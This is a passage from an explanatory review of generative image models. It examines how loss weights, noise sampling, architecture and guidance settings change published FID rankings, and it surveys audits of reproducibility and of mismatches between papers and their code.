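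This theory explains only part of the failure. When Kim widened the layer to 768, the limit fell to zero, but after 600 epochs the FIDs were still 5.7 for clean-image prediction, 140.6 for velocity and 330.6 for noise. Kim attributes part of the noise model's poor result to the division by t but leaves the velocity model's largely unexplained.

Kim's results also show that the best weights depend on the network. Switching from the clean-image loss to the noise loss cut FID from 11.79 to 2.20 for a CIFAR-10 U-Net that predicts clean images, but raised it from 23.9 to 36.8 for an ImageNet transformer that compresses its patches. *Training Flow Matching* recommends weights that grow like 1/(1 − t)² as the "go-to choice", but its FID comparison of weightings used only U-Nets.

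Even on CIFAR-10 with U-Nets, the two studies disagree about one comparison. When each model uses the loss that matches its output, Kim's clean-image model has a better FID than the noise model (11.79 against 25.49), while in *Training Flow Matching* the noise model has the better FID (7.15 against 16.02). The studies sample t differently, which changes the weights, but they also differ in network, training length, solver and FID software, so no single cause can be identified.

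### The weight hidden in the sampling of t

The effective weight of a noise level t is p(t) × w(t), where p(t) is the density from which training draws t and w(t) is the weight written in the loss. Kim notes that, in expectation, multiplying the loss by w(t) is the same as drawing t from a distribution proportional to p(t) × w(t). The two can differ in practice because a large weight on a rarely drawn noise level makes individual updates more erratic.

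Li and He draw a normal random number with mean μ and standard deviation 0.8 and convert it to a t between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. The density of t is

p(t) = 1/(0.8 × √(2π) × t × (1 − t)) × exp(−(ln(t/(1 − t)) − μ)²/(2 × 0.8²))

A lower μ produces noisier training images. The next table shows this density multiplied by the velocity loss's weight, 1/(1 − t)². The written loss is the same in every row.

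| Sampling of t | Effective weight at t = 0.1 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.23 | 4 | 100 |
| μ = 0 | 0.16 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| μ = −0.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

An error at t = 0.9 counts 81 times as much as one at t = 0.1 under uniform sampling, but a third as much under Li and He's default of μ = −0.8. Two papers could therefore print the same velocity loss and emphasise opposite ends of the noise range, so a paper that gives its loss but not how it samples t has not disclosed what the network was trained to minimise.

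Changing μ greatly affects scores. With clean-image prediction and the velocity loss, Li and He obtained an FID of 14.44 at μ = 0, 9.79 at μ = −0.4, 8.62 at μ = −0.8 and 8.99 at μ = −1.2. This 5.8-point range is about three times the difference between their best and worst losses for the same output. A team that used the noise loss with μ = −0.8 would get 10.45 and appear to beat a team that used the better velocity loss with μ = 0.

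This setting is easy to misreport. *Training Flow Matching* warns that non-uniform sampling changes the weighting and cites Li and He as an example, but it describes their normal distribution as having mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Li and He give a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8 for their ImageNet experiments at 256 pixels. They also replace 1 − t with 0.05 whenever it is smaller, which caps the velocity weight at 400. At t = 0.99, the weight would otherwise be 10,000. Reproducing the objective therefore requires the cap as well as the formula and the sampling distribution.

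Kim proposes a model of how effective weights influence image quality. It assumes that a network's velocity error at each noise level is inversely proportional to the effective weight there, and that errors on nearly clean images reduce quality the most. It correctly predicts that the clean-image loss will do worst on U-Nets that output clean images or velocities. The model, which Kim describes as a heuristic, fails on simple two-dimensional data and on the transformer with compressed patches.

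### Regularisation strength and seeds in VAEs

The weights on separate terms of a loss raise a similar problem, which researchers studied in VAEs before diffusion models became common. Many VAE variants add or strengthen a penalty so that the latent variables capture separate features of the data, a goal called disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six such methods on seven data sets of simple images. With six regularisation strengths per method and 50 seeds per strength, this came to 12,600 models across the seven data sets. All of them used the same network, optimiser, batch size and number of latent variables.

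The team then measured how well these choices predicted the disentanglement scores. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance, and the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed. Runs with a lucky seed and a bad regularisation strength often scored higher than runs with an unlucky seed and a good strength.

Locatello and colleagues concluded that seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the choice of method. That is true of the two combined (63% to 37%), but regularization strength alone added only 22 percentage points, less than the method. The shares also depend on the six strengths the team picked, and a narrower range would have made strength look less important. The team fixed these values before seeing results, which avoids favouring one method but may have missed another's best setting.

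Good settings did not transfer reliably. The team chose the best setting using one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the data set and metric stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the metric also changed. Publishing only the winning strength therefore gives little help to anyone with different data.

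Stronger regularisation generally made the latent variables less correlated when the team sampled them from the encoder's distribution, as training does, but more correlated when the team used the mean of that distribution, as most papers do for evaluation. The extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that whether a representation counts as disentangled can depend on the metric. All these scores measure the latent variables and not the quality of generated images, so the percentages do not apply to FID.

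### Weights in the loss of an image autoencoder

Many current image generators work in two stages. An autoencoder first compresses images to latent variables, and a diffusion model then learns to generate those variables. The autoencoder's loss usually has four terms:

L = L_pixel + λ_p × L_perceptual + λ_a × L_adversarial + β × L_reg

The pixel term compares the original with the reconstruction directly. The perceptual term compares their features in an existing network, and the adversarial term comes from a GAN-style discriminator. L_reg is the usual VAE penalty for differences between the latent distribution and the prior.

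Published loss weights mean little without the scale of each loss term. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, report that pixel error was around 0.01 and feature errors around 1, while adversarial losses changed by orders of magnitude during training. To make the weights comparable, they rescaled the terms so that each weight equalled that term's share of the reconstruction gradient. They then varied the share of the perceptual or adversarial term from 0 to 1 at five values of β, using two autoencoders and two data sets.

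In every configuration, giving the perceptual or adversarial term a larger share of the loss reduced the information stored in the latent variables, even though β stayed the same. Images with matching features can still differ in many pixels, so the encoder can discard more information when the loss puts more weight on features. When the team adjusted β to hold the total information constant, the share still changed how evenly the encoder spread that information across the variables. Readers therefore can't interpret a value of β unless the paper also gives the rest of the loss. Strano and colleagues did not train generators on these latent variables, so their study does not show which mixture of loss terms produces the best images.

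The effect of a given β also depends on the number of latent variables. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) points out that the regulariser sums a penalty over every latent variable, so its total strength is roughly β times their number. If a paper compares a small and a large latent space at the same β, the large one gets more regularisation and may reconstruct images worse for that reason alone. To correct for this, *Laminating Representation Autoencoders* makes β inversely proportional to the number of variables.

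Averaging has a similar effect, as with the pixel sums and averages described earlier. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), which presents a music generator, uses a β of 0.01. The regularisation is stronger than this number suggests, because the reconstruction loss is averaged over tokens (small units of the musical sequence) while the regulariser applies once to the whole sequence. For a sequence of 300 tokens, 0.01 corresponds to a β of 3 in the standard formula. The equivalent β varies with sequence length, so no single figure holds for the whole model.

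Recent ablations, which remove or vary one part of a model at a time, show that these weights also affect the second stage. *SpeeDiff* (2026) varies β from 0 to 0.0001 on ImageNet and gets the best generated images at 0.00001. With β = 0, reconstructions remain good but generation gets worse, and too large a β harms both. Choosing β by reconstruction quality alone could therefore lead to a poor value for generation.

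*Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) generally favours autoencoders without this regulariser, but reports an exception on CelebA, where a β of 0.0001 gave an FID of 63.64, compared with 66.06 for a plain autoencoder and 64.70 for the paper's own method. The encoder, decoder and diffusion network were identical. The result comes from one seed and 2,048 generated images, so it is weak evidence for this order, but it suggests that the best choice depends on the data.

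The adversarial term can have a larger effect. *GEAR* (2026) trains an autoencoder together with a model that generates images piece by piece. Removing the adversarial loss worsened the FID of reconstructions from 1.64 to 5.86 and that of generated images from 10.63 to 16.35. Even a very small adversarial weight can visibly change the images. *Images are Worth Variable Length of Representations* (2025) uses a weight of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which sharpened details. A weight ten times larger made a dog's fur look even sharper but distorted shapes and added content that was not in the original.

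Ablations that add terms one after another are harder to interpret. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) reports that the FID of generated images was 8.92 after adding a masking loss and 5.98 after adding a perceptual loss in the final stage. PSNR fell from 32.01 to 31.52 over the same stages, so generation improved while pixel accuracy got slightly worse. The benefit of the perceptual loss may depend on the terms already present, so adding the terms in another order could attribute a different share of the improvement to each. Testing every combination of four terms would settle this with only 16 training runs, but for just one weight per term.

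## Experiments that change the architecture or the sampling settings

The best prediction target for a diffusion model depends on the network. The 2018 search over GAN losses used one shared architecture and left open whether it suited every loss. To study the network's contribution, researchers change its architecture in steps and score each version. They can also keep a trained network and change only how it generates images. Both kinds of change have reversed the ranking of well-known models.

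### From StyleGAN2 to R3GAN in four steps

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) turned StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, into a new model called R3GAN. They argue that StyleGAN2 without its many tricks still resembles a network from 2015, whereas diffusion models have adopted newer designs. They trained every version on FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs 256 pixels wide, until the discriminator had received five million real images.

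| Version | Change | FID | Generator parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | StyleGAN2 | 7.52 | 24.8 million |
| B | Ten features removed | 12.46 | 18.9 million |
| C | New loss | 11.65 | 18.9 million |
| D | Modern residual network | 9.95 | 23.4 million |
| E | Wider layers with grouped convolutions | 7.05 | 23.1 million |

Version B removes features including the layers that control an image's style at each resolution and a statistic the discriminator uses to gauge how varied a batch of images is. It also removes the rescaling of weights during training, so the team had to cut the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.00005.

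The new loss in version C builds on an earlier idea, the relativistic GAN. An ordinary discriminator scores real and generated images separately. Here it scores them in pairs:

L = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))], with f(s) = −log(1 + e^(−s))

D rates how fake an image looks, x is a real image and G(z) is a generated one. The discriminator tries to raise L and the generator tries to lower it. When real and generated images are scored separately, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary, even if it produces only a few kinds of image. Pairing each generated image with a real one prevents this. The loss also penalizes how steeply D changes at real images (R1) and at generated ones (R2), whereas StyleGAN2 uses only R1.

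Huang and colleagues prove that either penalty is enough for training to converge if it starts close to the solution. Without a penalty, training may never converge. In their simplest example, the data are a single point at 0, the generator produces a single point θ, and the discriminator computes ψ × x. Then θ² + ψ² stays constant, so training circles the solution forever.

To isolate the effect of the loss, the team trained a small fixed network on StackedMNIST, a set of digit images with 1,000 equally common types. With only the R1 penalty, training diverged under both the ordinary and the paired loss. With both penalties, the network generated 693 of the 1,000 types when trained with the ordinary loss and all of them when trained with the paired loss.

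### Dividing the gain between loss and network

FID fell by 5.4 points from version B to version E, with 0.8 points (15%) coming from the new loss and 4.6 points (85%) from the new network. But these shares depend on the order of the steps. Huang and colleagues added the loss to the old network, which they suspected was limiting the score, and their table has no run of the final network with StyleGAN2's loss. If that run had diverged, as the small network did on digits, the new loss would also deserve credit for making the new network usable. The step from C to D also enlarged the generator by 24%, so some of its 1.7-point gain may come from size rather than design.

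Some smaller choices helped one network and harmed another. StyleGAN2's generator has output skips, which add up images from several resolutions, but Version D's score improved from 10.17 to 9.95 without them. A residual network (ResNet) also improved Version D's generator, although StyleGAN2's creators had found that it made theirs worse. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each team built its residual blocks, including where the resizing happens and whether the block divides its output by √2. Kurach and colleagues had found details of this kind missing from papers. The number format also affected training, which broke down with the 16-bit format that several StyleGAN versions use but worked with BFloat16, another 16-bit format.

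Versions B to E mostly inherited StyleGAN2's training settings, and with them R3GAN's FID was only 6% lower than StyleGAN2's. The team then tuned the settings for the final model only and trained it on 200 million images instead of five million. Its FID fell to 2.75, 27% below StyleGAN2's published 3.78. This larger lead combines the effects of design, tuning and training length. StyleGAN2's creators had also tuned their model, but nobody retuned it alongside R3GAN.

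### Whether diffusion models beat GANs

Huang and colleagues also compared the tuned R3GAN with diffusion models. The table shows the best diffusion model in each comparison, excluding models that need only a few steps. R3GAN runs its network once per image.

| Data set | R3GAN | Diffusion model | Network runs per image for diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 pixels | 2.75 | LDM, 4.98 | 200 |
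| FFHQ, 64 pixels | 1.95 | EDM, 2.39 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | VP, 2.48 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | EDM, 2.23 | 79 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 1.27 | DDPM-IP, 2.87 | 1,000 |

These results undermine the general claim that diffusion models outperform GANs. Earlier studies often compared GANs that used old networks with diffusion models that used new ones, so part of the performance gap came from the networks.

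The results do not establish the opposite claim. Huang and colleagues tuned R3GAN but took the diffusion scores from earlier papers. Their CIFAR-10 table also omits EDM, although EDM did much better than VP on the small FFHQ images (2.39 against 3.39). On ImageNet at 64 pixels, R3GAN covered slightly less of the variety in the real images, with a recall of 0.59 against about 0.63 for many diffusion models. They have not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

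Another GAN, StyleGAN-XL, has a lower FID than R3GAN on several of these data sets, but its discriminator contains a classifier trained on ImageNet, and FID also relies on such a classifier. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this overlap improved FID without making the images look better to human judges.

### Improved MeanFlow and its predecessor

Flow models normally need many steps to generate an image. MeanFlow, introduced in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025), needs only one, because its network predicts the average velocity u between two moments r and t instead of the velocity v at one moment:

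u = (1/(t − r)) × ∫ᵣᵗ v dτ

Multiplying both sides by t − r and differentiating with respect to t removes the integral:

u = v − (t − r) × du/dt

Training makes the network satisfy this equation. Calculating du/dt requires v, an average over all the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. The original method substitutes the velocity of a single training example, which varies a lot. *Improved Mean Flows* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own prediction of v instead, and the training loss becomes much steadier.

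Their largest model has 610 million parameters and an FID of 1.72 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, compared with 676 million parameters and an FID of 3.43 for the largest original MeanFlow. Despite having fewer parameters, the new model has 48 layers instead of 28, takes 47% more computation per image, and trained for 800 epochs instead of 240. Multiplying the increases in computation per image and epochs gives roughly five times as much training computation.

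Geng and colleagues added their changes one at a time to a smaller, base-size model.

| Change | FID | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeanFlow | 6.17 | – | – |
| New training objective | 5.68 | 0.49 | 18% |
| Adjustable guidance | 4.57 | 1.11 | 40% |
| New way to feed conditions into the network | 4.09 | 0.48 | 17% |
| Newer transformer blocks | 3.82 | 0.27 | 10% |
| 640 epochs instead of 240 | 3.39 | 0.43 | 15% |

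The two architectural changes together contributed 27%, more than the new objective. The change to guidance contributed most. The original MeanFlow fixes its guidance scale before training, whereas the improved version takes as inputs both the scale and the guidance interval (the range of noise levels at which guidance applies), so a user can choose them after training. Making only the scale adjustable lowered FID by 0.16, and adding the interval lowered it by another 0.95. Geng and colleagues report each model at its best scale and interval, so this gain includes the benefit of tuning after training.

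The last step may change the batch size as well as the training length. The paper lists a batch size of 256 for the ablations and 1,024 otherwise. If the 640-epoch model used the larger batch, it received a third fewer updates than the 240-epoch models, although it processed more images.

The shares also change with model size. For the largest model, a simpler version of the new objective lowered FID from 3.43 to 2.99 on its own, which is 26% of the total improvement to 1.72. At base size, the same version's FID was still 5.97. Nobody has measured how much of the large model's remaining 1.27-point gain came from guidance, architecture or training.

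Which version of the objective scored better also depended on guidance. The simpler version reuses the main network to predict v, while the other adds extra layers for this during training. The simpler version scored better without guidance (29.42 against 30.76, where lower is better) but worse with it (5.97 against 5.68).

The more recent *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) changes fewer things at once. Its one-step model, W-Flow, uses the same generator architecture as an earlier method, Drifting Models, and mostly the same hyperparameters. W-Flow reaches an FID of 1.29, and its version with 133 million parameters beats a Drifting model with 463 million. Because most settings came from the older method, favourable tuning of W-Flow is a less likely explanation for its lead.

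### A network that wins on one input and loses on another

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) contains a clearer example of a change in architecture reversing a ranking. Its method, RAE, replaces the usual VAE encoder with DINOv2, an existing image-recognition network, and trains a diffusion model on DINOv2's features. The paper compares a standard diffusion transformer, DiT-XL, with a version that has an extra head of two very wide layers. Both models were trained for 80 epochs and generated images without guidance.

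| Input to the diffusion model | FID of DiT-XL | FID with the wide head |
|---|---|---|
| VAE latent variables | 7.13 | 11.70 |
| DINOv2 features | 4.28 | 2.16 |
| Raw pixels | 51.09 | 30.56 |

A researcher would reject the head after testing it only on VAE latent variables but adopt it after testing it only on DINOv2 features. The paper attributes this difference to width, proving that a network narrower than its input tokens (the units a transformer processes) has a minimum error that training cannot remove, much like the limit Kim derived for compressed patches. VAE tokens contain few values, while DINOv2 tokens contain 768. But DiT-XL is already wider than 768, so this limit cannot fully explain why more width helps.

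The comparison between the two kinds of input depends on another setting, the noise schedule. The same amount of noise hides less of an input that has more values, so the paper increases the noise for large inputs. If t is the share of noise and m the number of values in the input, the new share is

t′ = αt/(1 + (α − 1)t), with α = √(m/4,096)

The VAE produces 4,096 values per image, so α is 1 and the noise level doesn't change. DINOv2 produces 196,608, so α is about 6.9, and an example that would have been 50% noise becomes 87% noise. On DINOv2 features, DiT-XL had an FID of 23.08 without this correction and 4.81 with it. A team that left out the correction would have concluded that VAE latents, with an FID of 7.13, are a much better input than DINOv2 features.

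### Guidance can decide the order

The claim in the title of Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, rested partly on the use of guidance in sampling. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, their diffusion model ADM has an FID of 10.94 without guidance and 4.59 with it; BigGAN's FID is 6.95. Later tables do not always distinguish the two ADM scores. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* lists 10.94 in a table whose scores are captioned as using guidance where applicable, while *Improved Mean Flows* lists 4.59.

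The usual method, classifier-free guidance, combines two predictions:

v_guided = v(z) + ω × (v(z, c) − v(z))

Here v(z, c) is the prediction for the requested class c, v(z) is the prediction without a class, and ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1 there is no guidance, and higher values exaggerate the effect of the class. Small MeanFlow models had an FID of 61.06 when trained with a scale of 1, 33.33 with 1.5, 20.15 with 2, 15.53 with 3 and 20.75 with 5.

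The next table adds more models to the comparison of RAE and Improved MeanFlow from *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models*. It gives FIDs against ImageNet's validation images, at each model's own listed scale and at the shared scale of 7. All models take 25 steps except SiT, a transformer-based flow model.

| Model | Own scale | FID at own scale | FID at scale 7 |
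|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | 1.42 | 2.61 | 11.60 |
| SiT | 1.5 | 3.83 | 22.44 |
| Improved MeanFlow, largest size | 6 | 5.62 | 6.20 |
| MeanFlow, base size | 1 | 7.74 | 25.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.5 | 20.14 | 20.81 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.5 | 25.67 | 28.45 |

SiT's rank also changes when RAE and Improved MeanFlow switch order. At a scale of 7, Improved MeanFlow moves from third to first, and SiT falls behind even Stable Diffusion. The benchmark uses 7 because it is common in software built on Stable Diffusion.

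At a scale of 7, Improved MeanFlow wins only on FID. On CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text description, RAE and SiT get 31.33 and 31.34, ahead of Improved MeanFlow's 30.49. They also beat it on PickScore, a prediction of human preference. FLUX.1 has the highest PickScore despite its poor FID. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion are at a disadvantage on this FID because they were trained on captioned web images and not on ImageNet's classes.

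In the paper's results on ImageNetV2, a smaller test set, the two SiT rows are almost certainly swapped, because an appendix gives the same scores the other way round. As printed, the rows make SiT appear to improve at a scale of 7.

### What the benchmark matched

The models used different amounts of computation despite the shared number of steps. In 25 steps, Improved MeanFlow runs its network 25 times and RAE at least 50 times, because RAE needs at least two runs per step. SiT uses an adaptive solver, which takes as many steps as it needs for a given accuracy. It averaged 63 network runs per image at its own scale and 156 at a scale of 7. SiT therefore used the most computation of the three leading models when it scored worst.

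The guidance scale may not mean the same thing for every model either. RAE's published guided scores use AutoGuidance, which *Semantics Lead the Way* (2025) describes as replacing the unconditional prediction with that of a weaker version of the model, but the benchmark labels every scale as classifier-free guidance. MeanFlow learns guidance during training, so its images can be guided even at its listed scale of 1, and a scale of 7 probably applies guidance twice. *SoFlow* (2025), another one-step model, also includes guidance in training, and the benchmark could not change it. The scale at which guidance has no effect also depends on the method. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) tests three guidance methods, two of which have no effect at 1 and one at 0.

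The benchmark did not match model sizes. It used the largest public version of each model, which for MeanFlow was a base-size network with large patches. Comparing that network with the largest Improved MeanFlow reveals little about the two methods, because increasing size alone improves the original MeanFlow's score from a published 6.17 at base size, with smaller patches, to 3.43 at the largest size.

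A model's "own" guidance scale is also easy to get wrong, because a paper may use one scale for its sample images and another for its headline FID. Geng and colleagues used a scale of 6 for their sample images, where they favoured the quality of individual images, and reported an FID of 3.92. Their headline FID of 1.72 comes from the scale and interval that gave the best FID. The benchmark used 6 and got 3.85 with one step, so it seems to have adopted the setting for sample images. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) likewise displays images made at a scale of 7, with an FID of 2.74.

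This choice affected the ranking. In the benchmark's additional tests, Improved MeanFlow had an FID of 3.24 at a scale of 3 with 25 steps, which would put it ahead of SiT's 3.83. The scale also determined whether extra steps helped. Increasing the steps from one to 25 worsened FID from 3.85 to 5.62 at a scale of 6 but improved it from 3.37 to 3.24 at a scale of 3. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that the best scale falls as the number of steps rises.

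The benchmark's scores also differ from published ones. SiT's FID is 3.83 in the benchmark, compared with a published 2.15, and Improved MeanFlow's is 3.85, compared with about 1.7, so Improved MeanFlow's clear lead becomes a tie. The benchmark paper cites different seeds and hardware as reasons, along with its use of validation images where some papers use training images. For RAE, it compares its guided score of 2.86 with a published 2.16, but the RAE paper reports 2.16 for a model without guidance after 80 epochs. The RAE paper's guided score after 800 epochs is 1.13.

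Small differences in evaluation can affect how the best models rank. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* found that generating exactly 50 images per class gives an FID about 0.1 lower than drawing classes at random, so the paper re-evaluated several baselines with 50 images per class. Its guided FID of 1.13 is only 0.02 below that of REPA-E, one of those baselines, so sampling classes differently for the two models could have determined which scored better.

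### Equal settings and equally tuned settings

Using the same settings for every model takes less compute than tuning each one and leaves little room to favour one through extra tuning. It also shows which model works best when users need a particular setting, such as a fixed number of steps for speed. Between two versions of one model, where a scale has the same meaning, it can isolate the effect of another change. Between different kinds of model, however, it favours whichever one happens to work best near the shared value.

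Tuning the models equally shows which does better when users choose good settings for each. Even for sampling settings, which take little compute to tune, the researcher has to decide which values to try and which score to optimise. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* reports that the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, often keeps improving after FID has reached its minimum, so tuning for one score can harm the other. A model with an adjustable guidance interval also has more combinations of settings to try than one with only a guidance scale.

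Plotting scores over a range of scales avoids having to choose a single scale. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* plots FID and Inception Score this way for W-Flow and Drifting Models, and W-Flow has the better trade-off between the two metrics.

Running each model at its creators' published setting does not make the tuning equal, since some creators may have searched harder than others, optimized a different score or used a different number of steps. The benchmark's additional tests do not make it equal either. Improved MeanFlow's best FID on the benchmark, 3.12 at a scale of 3 with five steps, is the lowest of dozens of combinations, while SiT's 3.83 is the better of only two.

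## Audits of what papers and their code disclose

Changing one setting at a time shows how much that setting can affect a score, but not how often published papers omit or misreport it. To find out, researchers have repeated published results, compared papers with their code and counted what authors disclose.

### Repeating the results of 36 papers

In 2026, Wang and colleagues audited papers from ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as part of a project on making released code easier to reuse. They started with that year's 742 Spotlight papers, of which 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. They drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14, because six lacked code or other necessary files, four needed too much computing power, and four relied on closed commercial models. Judging by their titles, about eight of the remaining 36 concern diffusion models, flow models or image generation.

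From the main tables of these papers, the team took 1,463 scores for the papers' own methods. Five people tried to reproduce each score on separate servers, starting from the same version of the code. They could use AI coding agents but had to inspect the scripts and settings themselves. If the paper and the code disagreed, they had to follow the paper. A published score counted as reproduced if its distance from the average of the five new scores was no more than

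max(2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5), 1% of the average)

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The first term, about 3 × s, is the standard 95% margin for predicting one more run from five earlier ones.

| Outcome | Scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced, with the five runs spanning at most 10% of the published score | 701 | 47.9% |
| Reproduced, with the five runs further apart | 328 | 22.4% |
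| Ran, but disagreed with the published score | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing files, software conflicts or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The first two rows add up to 70.3%. Of the 1,212 scores for which the team obtained comparison results, 15% did not match the paper.

The second row is weak evidence of agreement. If five runs span 10% of the score, the margin is typically about 12% on either side, and it grows with the spread. R3GAN's 6% lead over StyleGAN2, before any tuning, would fall within that margin. The sample probably also makes the field look better than it is, because it includes only highly rated papers with usable code.

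### Contradictions between paper and code

Wang and colleagues also had AI agents compare the papers with their code without running it. The agents listed what each paper required, then looked for the code that implemented it. They recorded a contradiction only if the code differed from an explicit statement in the paper. They found 238 contradictions, 44 cases where the code for a step was missing, and 11 where the paper did not specify a choice.

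| What the contradiction concerned | Contradictions | Scores affected | Papers affected (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 41 | 287 | 26 |
| Objective, including the loss | 41 | 400 | 22 |
| Data | 40 | 298 | 20 |
| Architecture | 33 | 209 | 18 |
| Evaluation procedure | 30 | 261 | 20 |
| Training procedure | 22 | 176 | 16 |
| Metric | 21 | 112 | 13 |
| Implementation of baselines | 5 | 4 | 3 |
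| Other | 5 | – | – |

Hyperparameters, objectives and architectures account for almost half of the contradictions. Contradictory hyperparameters were also the most widespread problem, affecting 72% of the papers.

One contradiction concerns the loss of a diffusion model. The paper describes an unsquared distance between the network's prediction and the target, but the code squares it. If e is the prediction error, the two losses have different gradients:

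gradient of ‖e‖ = e/‖e‖, which always has length 1

gradient of ‖e‖² = 2e, which has length 2‖e‖

Squaring the loss gives more influence to noise levels with large errors, because an example with an error of 10 then produces a gradient with respect to the prediction ten times as large as one with an error of 1. Without squaring, every training example produces a gradient of the same size.

Squaring the distance also changes what an ideal network would learn, whereas reweighting a squared error does not. Suppose a noisy value could equally well have come from 0, 0 or 9. The squared loss is lowest when the network predicts the mean, 3, while the unsquared loss is lowest at the median, 0. Anyone who builds the model from the paper therefore trains it towards a different target. Nobody measured how much this changed the published scores.

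Another paper, on generative models whose samples must satisfy constraints, gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its released training scripts and 171 saved settings files use 0.001. The five people still reproduced 60 of the paper's scores under rules that required the learning rate stated in the paper. Either the learning rate made little difference to these scores or the margins were wide enough to hide its effect.

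Settings mattered more for HELIX, a model that fills gaps in time series. The paper omits the batch size and learning rate. The released code used a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of about 0.00063, but an older version in the repository's history, whose architecture matched the paper, used 8 and about 0.00058. An agent that restored the paper's architecture but kept the newer settings got an error of 0.153 on one task. Another attempt, with the older settings, got 0.130, inside the accepted range of 0.125 to 0.134. On a second task, the error was 0.505 with the newer settings and 0.412 with the older ones. Other details may also have differed between the attempts, but a reader would have had to search old versions of the code to find the settings that worked.

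The 11 cases in which a paper did not specify a choice greatly understate how much papers leave out, because this audit was designed to find contradictions. For the same 36 papers, agents also wrote reproduction guides that list 932 ambiguous or unspecified details, or about 26 per paper. Some are scientifically trivial, such as a software package that had changed its name. Others affect the score directly. One paper did not state whether to add or average several distances, and an agent that added them reported 60 instead of the average, 15.

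The contradictions affect 669 different scores. Only 434 of the 1,463 scores failed to reproduce, so at least 235 of the affected scores were reproduced. If the agents' findings are correct, a reproduced score is poor evidence that the code follows the paper.

No human validated those findings, but Baumgärtner and Gurevych provide a rough guide to how reliable they might be. They checked 224 discrepancies that three language models had reported in 20 papers and that were not already on their list. They found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports were genuine, compared with 86% for GPT-5 and 67% for the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B. At those rates, between 160 and 224 of the 238 contradictions would be real. The audit could also have missed contradictions, since the best models in their tests found only 46.7% of known discrepancies. The ICML audit followed a different procedure, so its error rates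 may differ.

Because the reproduced scores are all for the papers' own methods, the audit is also of little help in judging comparisons.

### Discrepancies that other researchers noticed

Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected discrepancies that people had already reported, rather than choosing papers at random. Their first source was GitHub, where most researchers publish code and users can report problems as "issues". They gathered 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 candidates, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. Their second source was 171 published reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. A language model extracted 132 candidates from these, and the researchers kept 65.

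Two stronger models then checked whether each discrepancy was present in the paper and code, and the researchers settled disagreements between the models. This left 92 discrepancies in 72 papers. The collection also contains 543 artificial discrepancies for testing language models, but these provide no evidence about real papers.

In SciCoQA, a mismatch counts only if it meaningfully changes the method, the experiment or a formula. The definition excludes mismatched defaults that a user can override, ordinary bugs and routine programming details. The learning rate of 0.001 in the ICML example would therefore probably not count, although all 171 settings files used it. SciCoQA provides almost no evidence about misreported hyperparameters, the most widespread problem in the ICML audit. Losses, however, account for 24% of its real discrepancies, just behind the steps of an algorithm at 25%.

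The kinds of discrepancies people find depend on how they look for them. Of the 42 discrepancies from GitHub, 71% were differences between what the paper described and what the code did, and only about 10% were important steps that the paper left out. Half of the 50 from reproduction reports were such omissions, so an audit based only on GitHub issues would make omissions look rare. One possible reason for the difference is that a GitHub user checks particular lines against the paper, while someone reproducing the whole paper needs every detail and notices when one is missing.

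None of these figures shows how common discrepancies are, because most users never file an issue and some of the repositories contain a third party's version of a method. The closer check of 20 papers gives a better idea of how many problems a flawed paper can have. Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted 129 discrepancies, or about 6.5 per paper, after adding the genuine ones that the models had found and removing minor ones, which were mostly mismatched settings. The ICML audit found 6.6 contradictions per paper, but the similarity is partly a coincidence, because the two audits counted different things and all 20 papers were already known to have a discrepancy.

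### Code release from 2021 to 2025

Readers can find such discrepancies only if the authors release their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched more than 55,000 papers accepted at five leading conferences for links to code, tried to download each repository, and used a language model to classify its contents. The table shows their counts as percentages of accepted papers. ICCV takes place every other year.

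| Conference | Training code, 2021 | Training code, 2023 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, 2023 | Training or test code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 37% | 43% | 43% | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV | 40% | 46% | – | 35% | 48% | 41% |
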